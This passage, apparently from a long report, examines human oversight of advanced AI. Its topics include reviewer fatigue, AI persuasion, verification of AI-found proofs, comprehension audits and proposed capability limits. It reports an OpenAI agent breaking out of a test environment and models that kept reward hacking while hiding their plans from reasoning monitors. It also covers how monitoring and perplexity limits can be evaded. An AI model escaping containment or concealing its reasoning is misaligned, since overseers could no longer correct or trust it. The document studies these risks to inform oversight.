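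Attention also declines. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people detect a signal less well as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer, and that operators check a reliable machine less as it fails less often. In a simulated baggage search published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed about 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. When targets are rare, searchers become more willing to say that nothing is there. In reviews of automated decisions, this means fewer needless overrides of correct decisions but more missed errors.

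People who supervise AI agents face a related problem, approval fatigue, in which they stop reading the requests they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects this to the "irony of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operators are when they have to step in. The paper also warns that developers may train later models on these careless approvals.

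However, familiarity does not make people trust machines as much as their record deserves. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but not as much more as the improvement warrants. So they can check a good system too little and still override it too often.

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally harmful, which suits decisions about benefit claims better than decisions about power grids. If letting one bad decision through did as much harm as 100 needless refusals, the reviewer in the table would still be worth having at an error rate of 0.1%, because stopping eight bad decisions would outweigh spoiling 500 good ones. An oversight body that reviews only decisions that could do great and permanent harm can therefore be worth having even if its refusals are fairly often wrong. This does not hold when refusing is also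 dangerous, as it was for the grid panel on day 30.

### When the system makes its own case

Reviewers often learn about a recommendation from the system that made it. If that system is also good at persuading people, the reviewers' approval is weaker evidence that the recommendation is sound.

The largest experiments on AI persuasion tested political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive version moved people's agreement by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Conversation worked substantially better than a written message, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

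Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The best instruction was to use a lot of facts and evidence. Models that made more checkable claims in a conversation changed more minds.

They also made more false claims. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that the false claims were what persuaded people, so a model could perhaps be just as persuasive while staying accurate. But someone who hears dozens of claims in under ten minutes cannot check them all, and the number of claims seems to be persuasive in itself.

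*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports similar experiments during election campaigns. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. Models that could not use facts were much less persuasive. The study also found that models arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

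Most of these people had no professional duty to resist. An overseer could question a system for weeks with advisers present, and would know that a mistake might affect millions of people. The usual advice is to give reviewers more information, but that looks risky if the system chooses the information. Overseers could protect themselves somewhat by recording their own view before seeing the system's, as people checking an AI delegate would, and by having staff check a random sample of its claims.

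### From radiologists to a superintelligence

The decline in attention applies directly to an engineer who approves hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day, but much less to twelve people who meet once and have a month to judge a single plan under public scrutiny. Nearly all the experiments gave reviewers only minutes per case and no staff, so a well-funded oversight body should do better, at least on problems its members could in principle understand.

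In other ways, the experiments were too easy. The physicians faced errors that a competent colleague could have recognised. These were ordinary mistakes or ones that researchers had planted, whereas a system with its own aims could choose errors that its reviewers were likely to miss. With a superintelligence, the decisions that most needed checking would also be the hardest to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

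No experiment has tested people reviewing a system that far exceeds them at every part of the task, so we can't estimate a failure rate for that case from these results. The results still make it unreasonable to assume that a person with a veto will catch serious errors, because specialists often miss errors in their own field.

Airports test their screeners by projecting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags, which keeps the screeners alert and shows supervisors how many they miss. An oversight body could test itself the same way, by planting a few known flaws in each plan and counting how many its members find. If they miss most of them, the body should not approve the plan. But people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, so a perfect score would not show that the members could find other kinds.

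## Mathematicians judging proofs found by AI

Unlike the physicians and recruiters in the experiments, mathematicians now review work they could not have produced themselves. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades, and the specialists had to decide whether to accept the answers. They could often decide with confidence because some mathematical answers are far easier to check than to find.

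### A counterexample anyone can check

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns rules that use polynomials to move every point in space to a new position. Such a rule is reversible if no two points land in the same place, because each point can then be traced back to where it started. The rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the rule is reversible over a small enough region. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole rule is reversible.

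On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. The counterexample moves the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Much of the checking is school arithmetic. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

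Finding the rule was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. A rule of this size could have a determinant with 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel. Each of the three coordinates has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly fail.

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a program called Isabelle. Other people posted checks in a similar program, Lean, on the day of the announcement. None of them had to trust Claude Fable or know how it had found the rule.

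### What a proof checker does

Most proofs are too long to check by hand in an afternoon. Isabelle and Lean are programs that check proofs when both the statement and its proof are written in a formal language. They accept a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. A persuasive style doesn't affect the result, though it might sway the judge of a debate between two AI systems.

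A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are treated as natural numbers, so a theorem about differences can be true without meaning what its author intended. A theorem can also assume a condition that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but worthless.

The statement is usually much shorter than the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the theorem's formal statement takes up nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function, which makes it hard to rig. A specialist who reads those nine lines carefully can know that the theorem is true without reading the 199-page paper.

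But somebody has to read the nine lines. The paper was one of hundreds that OpenAI released on the same day, which together covered 372 open problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Leech and colleagues report that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

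Translating a proof into Lean can also be hard. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a step that he left out of a published proof because it was so obvious, but that is very complicated to formalise. He was explaining why some of OpenAI's results in his field lacked Lean proofs. Before he could publish the explanation, OpenAI posted a Lean proof of one of those results.

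### A proof that its reviewers could not read

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a foundation of theoretical computer science since 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

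Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. Better methods need fewer steps, but under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. The AI found a method that needs about 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, leaving aside constant factors in the exponent. As *n* grows, this exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*, so no such *c* exists.

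The result came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker version, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then, Anthropic had released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions that did not aim for the best possible bound. A month later, Cook reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

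Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, found the first text he received from OpenAI completely unreadable. Xu Yue (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a Chinese news report, says that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT produced a clearer version before OpenAI published anything. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. A working group now plans to write a proof that people can read in full, and to hold review meetings online by the end of the year and in person in 2027.

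Even a proved theorem can mean less than a reader expects. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, then calculated how large an input must be before the method saves any work. The method tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input large enough for it to help. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this, because the theorem makes no claim about practical use.

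### When the answer key is wrong

Theoretical physicists can rarely use a proof checker. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) instead tested AI agents by comparing their final answers with solutions that physicists had worked out. Its 50 unpublished problems come from current research, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, got 98% of them right at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

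Several of its answers were at first marked wrong because the physicists' solutions contained mistakes. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, calls this the most remarkable part of the study. Other tests have the same problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded six sets of physics problems and found flaws in all six. Those flaws accounted for 63% of the errors the experts examined, and in many cases the model was right and the official solution was wrong.

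The physicists could settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation. If the problem had been beyond them, they would have had two conflicting answers and no way to choose between them. Comparing answers also can't catch a mistake that the model and the physicist both make. An overseer who rejected every answer that differed from her own would have rejected correct answers, and training a model on her verdicts would have taught it her errors.

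### Verifying and understanding

A mathematician can verify that a result is true without understanding why. Understanding it means being able to explain why it is true and to say what would change if the assumptions did. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of an important new proof. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," he writes in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He only really understood the result years later, after he and a colleague found another way to prove it.

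The Jacobian counterexample is easy to verify, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why three points map to the same place. Tao gives a reason, building on geometric explanations that others worked out after the announcement. If A, B and C are three different linear polynomials, the cubic ABC can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, as A × BC, B × AC or C × AB. Three different pairs have the same product, so the multiplication can't be reversed overall. It can still be reversed near each of these pairs. For example, if A and BC change very slightly, the new linear factor stays close to A, so it is easy to pick out from the new product.

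The counterexample is this multiplication in disguise, restricted to three dimensions. Tao can show by calculation that the disguise works, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen can explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula but not the numbers in front of them.

Huiberts, in *Community and Company*, argues that whoever proves a theorem takes on a duty to explain it, including which steps are new, and that OpenAI shirks this duty by releasing poorly written proofs in bulk. Huiberts also argues that the releases discourage other people from doing the work properly, because they can no longer publish the result as their own. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and describes asking outside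 experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Fortnow says that people wrote plenty of unreadable proofs before AI did, and that he has accepted several famous theorems on trust.

For an overseer, understanding matters most when circumstances change. Suppose a program has verified that the northern lines in the 40,000-page grid plan will hold at −25°C, and then a supplier delivers a different transformer. The verified claim covered only the old transformer, so someone who knows why the lines would have held can judge whether the new one matters, while everyone else has to ask the system again.

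### A conference asks authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because researchers can now produce papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the concern that speakers might be unable to answer basic questions about their own work. Its 99-member programme committee adopted these rules by vote, as experiments:

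- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and the organisers publish every submission.
- An author must record a video explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI but should disclose how.

The first rule is meant to protect the reviewers' time. STOC's last two editions each drew about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Even with the limit in place, the STOC list shows 1,665, or about 17 per committee member.

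The video is the main attempt to keep human understanding in the process. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to appear and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, even though the field used to care most about whether a theorem was new and correct.

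An author could still rehearse an explanation that an AI had written, because nobody can interrupt a recording. A live examination would be harder to fake. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement in which a group of theory faculty recommends one for hiring. They would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test how thoroughly the candidate understands them, for example in a talk at a blackboard. Fortnow suggests that an AI could conduct such interviews. That would save time, but in an oversight body it would mean that an AI judges the overseers' competence.

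### Examining the people behind automated research

AI companies have a similar problem with their own research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, which means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can do this without understanding the work, and they call such approval "meaningless". They propose comprehension audits, which would work like this:

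1. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as a change to the way the company trains a model.
2. The people responsible explain it without AI help, as in the oral defence of a thesis.
3. The auditor grades them. Between them, they need a deep understanding of the design and of how the code behaves, and good familiarity with the findings.
4. If they fail, development of that work stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they can explain it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

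Auditors would examine only a sample, so they would be better at finding a careless team than a particular flaw. If a team fails to understand one in five of its contributions, ten random audits have an 89% chance of catching at least one of these (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if auditors examine one contribution in 20, they have a 95% chance of missing any particular dangerous change.

Bodkin and colleagues also make a large concession by not requiring staff to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already knows, which is often very little. A team could pass an audit without being able to say whether its new model would deceive people. This seems unavoidable, since a stricter standard would fail everyone, and they intend the audits to work alongside technical safeguards. They know of no company that has committed to stopping work when its staff can't explain it.

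*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) starts from the case where an AI agent writes code faster than people can read it. It proposes that people approve the decisions and agreements that a change must respect, such as which team controls a piece of data, instead of reading every change. Software would then check each change against those decisions and agreements.

Suppose reviewers can read 100 changes a day and catch 80% of those that rest on outdated information. Each change relies on five recorded facts, each with a 5% chance of being outdated, so about 23% of changes rest on at least one outdated fact. If the agent makes 100 changes a day, four or five flawed ones get through. If it makes 1,000, the reviewers can read only a tenth, and about 208 get through. An automatic check of all 1,000 that caught 90% of the flawed changes would let through about 23.

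These numbers are illustrative, and Gholinejad has not measured whether the approach works. The tool is Gholinejad's own, and the AI agent carries out part of the check itself, so the result is less independent than a Lean proof. A change can also pass because it agrees with a record that is wrong. Still, people can read a short list of decisions properly, whereas they would only skim 1,000 changes. The mathematician who reads nine lines instead of 199 pages benefits in the same way, though there a much stricter program checks the rest.

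### What an oversight body could borrow

Mathematicians have kept their authority over AI systems that can prove things they can't. If the determinant of Alpöge's rule had varied from place to place, a student could have shown it, and the counterexample would have failed whatever Claude Fable argued. Mathematicians agreed on what counts as a proof long before AI produced any, and they can check a claim without relying on the system that made it. When overseers have a test like this, a large capability gap weakens their position much less.

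An oversight body could therefore ask a system to put as much of a plan as possible into a form that other software can check. The panel judging the grid plan could have a program compare every disconnection setting, which would expose the conflict between pages 3,100 and 31,000 without anyone reading either. Engineers could also prove that the lines hold in a mathematical model of the network. They would then need measurements and trials to find out whether the model matches the real network.

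The panel could also turn a goal into a rule that a program can check, such as that no home may lose power for more than an hour. Its members would have to read that rule as carefully as a mathematician reads a formal statement. If "home" leaves out farm buildings where people sleep, a plan could pass the check and still leave those people without power for longer. But no program can determine whether an hour is the right limit, or how much more everyone else should pay to keep the valleys supplied. For most decisions about goals, people who disagree have no agreed test to run, so the panel can't show that it was right the way a mathematician can.

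## Limiting how far AI may exceed people: the OpenAI proposal and AI 2040

Mathematicians can judge proofs they could never have found because they have a test that works no matter who wrote the proof. An oversight body has no such test for most of its decisions, so its members have to follow the argument themselves. One way to keep that possible is to stop AI from getting too far ahead of them. OpenAI proposed such limits on 30 November 2026, and a group of forecasters had published a longer plan for slowing AI down in July.

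### OpenAI's two principles

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the November statement, in which OpenAI gives human control of the future as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the statement's two principles. The first would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, though the limit could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second would require a company to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

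Altman and Brockman don't think alignment would be enough, warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Conitzer's ants were in this position, controlling nothing even though a human council sincerely tried to do what they would have wanted.

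This is hard to reconcile with the first principle, under which better alignment methods would justify a wider gap. If an aligned system can still be beyond control, better alignment justifies a wider gap only if it also helps people understand the system.

OpenAI wants the limits to be shared because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because one of its agents had broken out of an isolated test environment, and it says the pause came at "a real competitive cost".

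### What the proposal leaves open

As Constantin points out, the statement does not specify where the first limit would be, name anyone to check that companies respect it, or set a penalty for those that don't. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't explain how it would decide. OpenAI took a similar position in 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds of AI systems and admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. OpenAI has since asked the public to rank chatbot replies, but kept the final decision for itself.

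A citizens' assembly could reasonably decide how much control people should risk for faster medical progress. Somebody would then have to turn its answer into a numerical limit on how far AI may exceed people, and that limit might have to be very strict. Under the rating formula that Engels and colleagues used, an overseer would need a lead of 382 points over the system to win 90% of the time. Human overseers of a superintelligence would be behind, so even a small gap is safe only if they have some other advantage, such as the power to approve a plan one region at a time.

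"Relative to people" could also mean relative to people with or without AI help. Suppose the twelve members of the grid panel use AI assistants, and regulators count that help as part of the members' ability. Every improvement in the assistants then makes the gap look smaller and allows a more capable system, even though the members are no better at noticing when their assistants are wrong. If regulators count only what people can do unaided, the limit hardly moves, because unaided people improve slowly.

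### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure of capability. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts a text it has not seen:

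perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the text's *i*th token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability were always 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and with perfect prediction it would be 1. The average inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is called the loss, and it always ranks models in the same order as perplexity.

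*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other methods in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training models to predict text. Predicting text rewards intelligence because, for example, a model that can do an engineer's calculation will be better at predicting the calculation's last line. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, which gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

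Because perplexity is an average, it can hide the abilities an overseer cares about. Suppose predicting ten of the tokens in a 1,000-token report requires understanding the engineering. One model gives the right token a probability of 1/100 at those ten positions and 1/2 everywhere else. Another gives it 1/2 everywhere. Only the second seems to understand the engineering, but their perplexities are 2.08 and 2.00, a difference of about 4%.

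Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. This is a serious problem for a limit, because someone has to set it before the models exist. If experts can't predict the score at which a model will learn to deceive its monitors, they can only set the limit well below their guess.

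The score also doesn't directly compare AI with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even quite small language models at predicting the next token. By this measure AI passed people years before it could do most of their work, so measuring the gap between them requires other tests.

Skill at persuasion and planning is even harder to infer from a perplexity score. Hackenburg and colleagues made a model up to 51% more persuasive by training it further after pretraining. A limit on the original model's perplexity would not have detected the change. Developers can likewise improve a model's skill at carrying out long plans by using reinforcement learning after pretraining.

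### Objections from Anthropic and others

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes Pachocki's figures and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

One problem with limiting loss is that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

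Mowshowitz makes the same point using OpenAI's graph, where GPT-5.2 scores barely higher than GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4 might have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. But pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the limit would now have more effect.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would allow. It covers 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models of any perplexity. The first rate is 52% of the second (plausible range 35% to 75%), so a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly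 to the leading companies, especially if a limit led them to put all their effort into later training.

Halving the speed might be very valuable, but the gap would still grow. Under a fixed limit, a system would take about four years to gain what it would otherwise gain in two. To keep the gap constant, regulators would have to keep tightening the limit and tell companies every year that the model permitted last year now predicts too well.

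Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could get round the limit by deliberately worsening a model's score, with almost no effort and without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable the model is. Even honest companies' scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 1/4, and another covers the same text in 50 longer tokens at 1/16 each, both give the whole text the same probability, but their perplexities are 4 and 16. Researchers can correct for this by measuring over a fixed length of text, as Ivanov did, but deliberate manipulation is harder to correct for.

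The third drawback is that companies limited in pretraining would focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track what a model can do once its training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

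These objections count against using perplexity as the only measure, which Pachocki did not propose. I think perplexity also has an advantage they don't address, which comes from how people monitor models.

### Why a model's reasoning becomes harder to trust

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and people or other models can read it. In the September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls reading this reasoning OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. If training rewards only the result, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning.

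OpenAI has tried to protect this since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The company hid the model's reasoning from users, mainly so that nobody would press it to make the reasoning more presentable. But OpenAI's tests show that it can rely on the method less and less, and Pachocki gives several causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

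The last cause is an argument for using perplexity. A model that improves by reasoning at greater length gives a monitor more to read, whereas one that improves through pretraining may gain abilities the monitor can't see. Perplexity misses gains from longer reasoning and measures something close to gains from pretraining, so it may work better as a warning that monitoring is about to fail than as a measure of overall capability. Nobody has yet shown that a particular score marks the point where monitoring fails.

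Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence by training on it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by penalising a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to take a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without doing its job. The model kept cheating but learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought it had improved. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

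OpenAI's first threshold gives a company a reason to make its models' reasoning look clean, because it has to prove they are still monitorable before it can train a stronger one. Training against suspicious passages is an easy way to do this, so assessors would have to test the monitoring without relying on it. They could give the model tasks with planted shortcuts, record from its actions which ones it took, and count how many it disclosed in its written reasoning. They would also need access to the training records to see whether anyone had penalised the reasoning. Even a good result would cover only the shortcuts the assessors had thought of, and a model that recognised the test might disclose more than it usually would.

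### A deal between the United States and China

OpenAI's limits depend on companies agreeing to them. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose that governments impose a slower pace. The group includes Daniel Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027*, whose better ending left a small committee in control of everything. The new scenario follows Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the US and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

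The plan has four parts:

- It buys time by forbidding the rapid acceleration that would follow if AI took over AI research.
- Developers publish how they design, train and align their models. What customers do with the models stays private.
- Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a decisive advantage.
- Either side can undo the other's gains if the deal collapses. Each might hold a switch that destroys the other's new chips, or build its new data centres in third countries, the US in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a war.

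The last part changes the incentives in a way that Landemore and Tang's assembly could not. In the earlier example, a company that valued a lead at 6 and a shared slowdown at 4 would race however much it trusted the others. If racing meant losing most of its new chips, the lead might be worth only 2, and the company would do better to keep the agreement.

Kokotajlo thinks checking compliance is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. He estimates that the equipment for these checks would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Critics are more worried about publishing the research. A newly published technique might make already downloaded models much more dangerous, and no government could take it back, though the plan tries to keep everything else reversible.

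AI 2040 gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if the plan happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. It may also come too late, since his median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the deal in the scenario.

### Living with a billion experts

In the mid-2030s, the countries in the scenario pause at AI that outperforms top human experts but is still recognisably like them. This resembles Conitzer's milder future, in which people can still follow an argument with enough effort and help. A good engineer could understand any page of such a system's grid plan.

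Limiting how clever each AI system may be would not limit how much work the systems produce for people to review. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them working on alignment, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, which is as much thinking as 100 billion people could do. If all eight billion people alive did nothing but review it, each would face more than 12 years of thought for every year they worked. The overseers would therefore also need limits on how many decisions the systems could take without approval, or would have to accept that they review only a small sample.

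The pause does give people years to learn how such systems fail. If they discovered that a training method produces dishonest models, they could start again without losing a race. They could also run checks that other arrangements leave no time for, such as paying people to study a subject for 2,000 hours and comparing their conclusions with those their AI delegates predicted.

### Who chooses the values in Plan A

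Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies and can see what the other governments' companies are doing, but there is no world regulator. Companies still choose what values to train into their models, but they must publish those values, which Kokotajlo compares to putting an ingredients label on food. Someone who disliked one company's choices could use another's model.

That is a real check on a company that wants to slip its own politics into a chatbot. It works less well for decisions that bind everybody. If a government has adopted a superintelligence, a person can't switch to a different one, any more than they can switch to a different electricity grid. The deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part in making chips. The Kenyan farmer whose living depends on these systems could read the label, but her government might have no say in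 the deal.

The epilogue of *AI 2040* describes one way to share out the future. Everyone gets tickets for property in space, worth on average about a ten-billionth of everything humanity could reach, and can sell them. Owners may do largely as they like, but the rules forbid slavery and torture. The *AI 2040* plan for space concedes that a superintelligence might need a good deal of thought to work out exactly what those rules cover, so an AI would be interpreting limits that people had set. It would need to know, for example, which experiences are bad for minds very unlike ours.

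One author told a reader that the epilogue was an attempt to make solutions concrete. In practice, the author said, people should mostly be handing off to the AIs by that point, because the AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The author agreed that making them that good could be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

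The authors see the smaller gap between AI and people as temporary, giving people time to build systems they can trust with the decisions. Their plan starts with AI systems that watch one another while teams of people try to break the safeguards. Researchers then use better training, and tools for inspecting models, to produce expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative. Vast numbers of those systems do further alignment research and finally design successors whose safety people can understand or even prove.

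Each of these checks depends on a human judgement that could be wrong. Someone has to decide that the teams tried hard enough, that the expert systems are honest rather than just well-behaved during tests, and that "safe" in the final proof means what people want it to mean. If four such judgements each independently had a 95% chance of being right, all four would be right only about 81% of the time. A long pause helps because people can repeat a check they doubt. But the last judgement concerns a superintelligence, and by then AI systems will have done most of the research that the judges rely on.

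Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so people would not face a deadline. They would still need a way to agree that alignment had been solved, and the benefits of ending the pause would become more tempting each year.

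## Handing decisions to the system: the dispute of autumn 2026

One of the people behind *AI 2040* thinks that by the end of its long pause, people should mostly be handing decisions to AI. In autumn 2026, people in and around the AI industry began to argue publicly about whether anyone should want that. Critics call the idea handoverism. GreaterWrong's *Handoff* defines a handoff as a group of humans granting AIs a position of trust, decision-making power or both, and gives the example of an AI company that lets its systems decide how to develop their successors. The dispute was mostly about much larger handoffs, in which AI would govern.

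### Alexander's case for handover

Scott Alexander defended handover in an October essay, "Against Against Handover". He distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists still put human interests first, but think that having aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests best. According to Parekh, Alexander finds this view plausible.

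Alexander treats the state as a provider of services. Few people want to run their own waterworks, and most judge a water company by whether the water is clean. If government is similar, people should judge it by how well it protects and provides for them, and being run by an AI is not in itself an objection. Someone who thinks self-government is part of what makes a state worth having will reject the comparison.

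Alexander's five arrangements give AI increasing control, starting with modest ones such as an elected AI. He calls them Kemalist AI, President Claude, the Parliament of Angels, the Night Watchman and God. The Parliament of Angels is a legislature of AI delegates. The Night Watchman shares its name with political philosophy's minimal state, which only protects people from violence and fraud. In the last arrangement, people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads Alexander as favouring this one.

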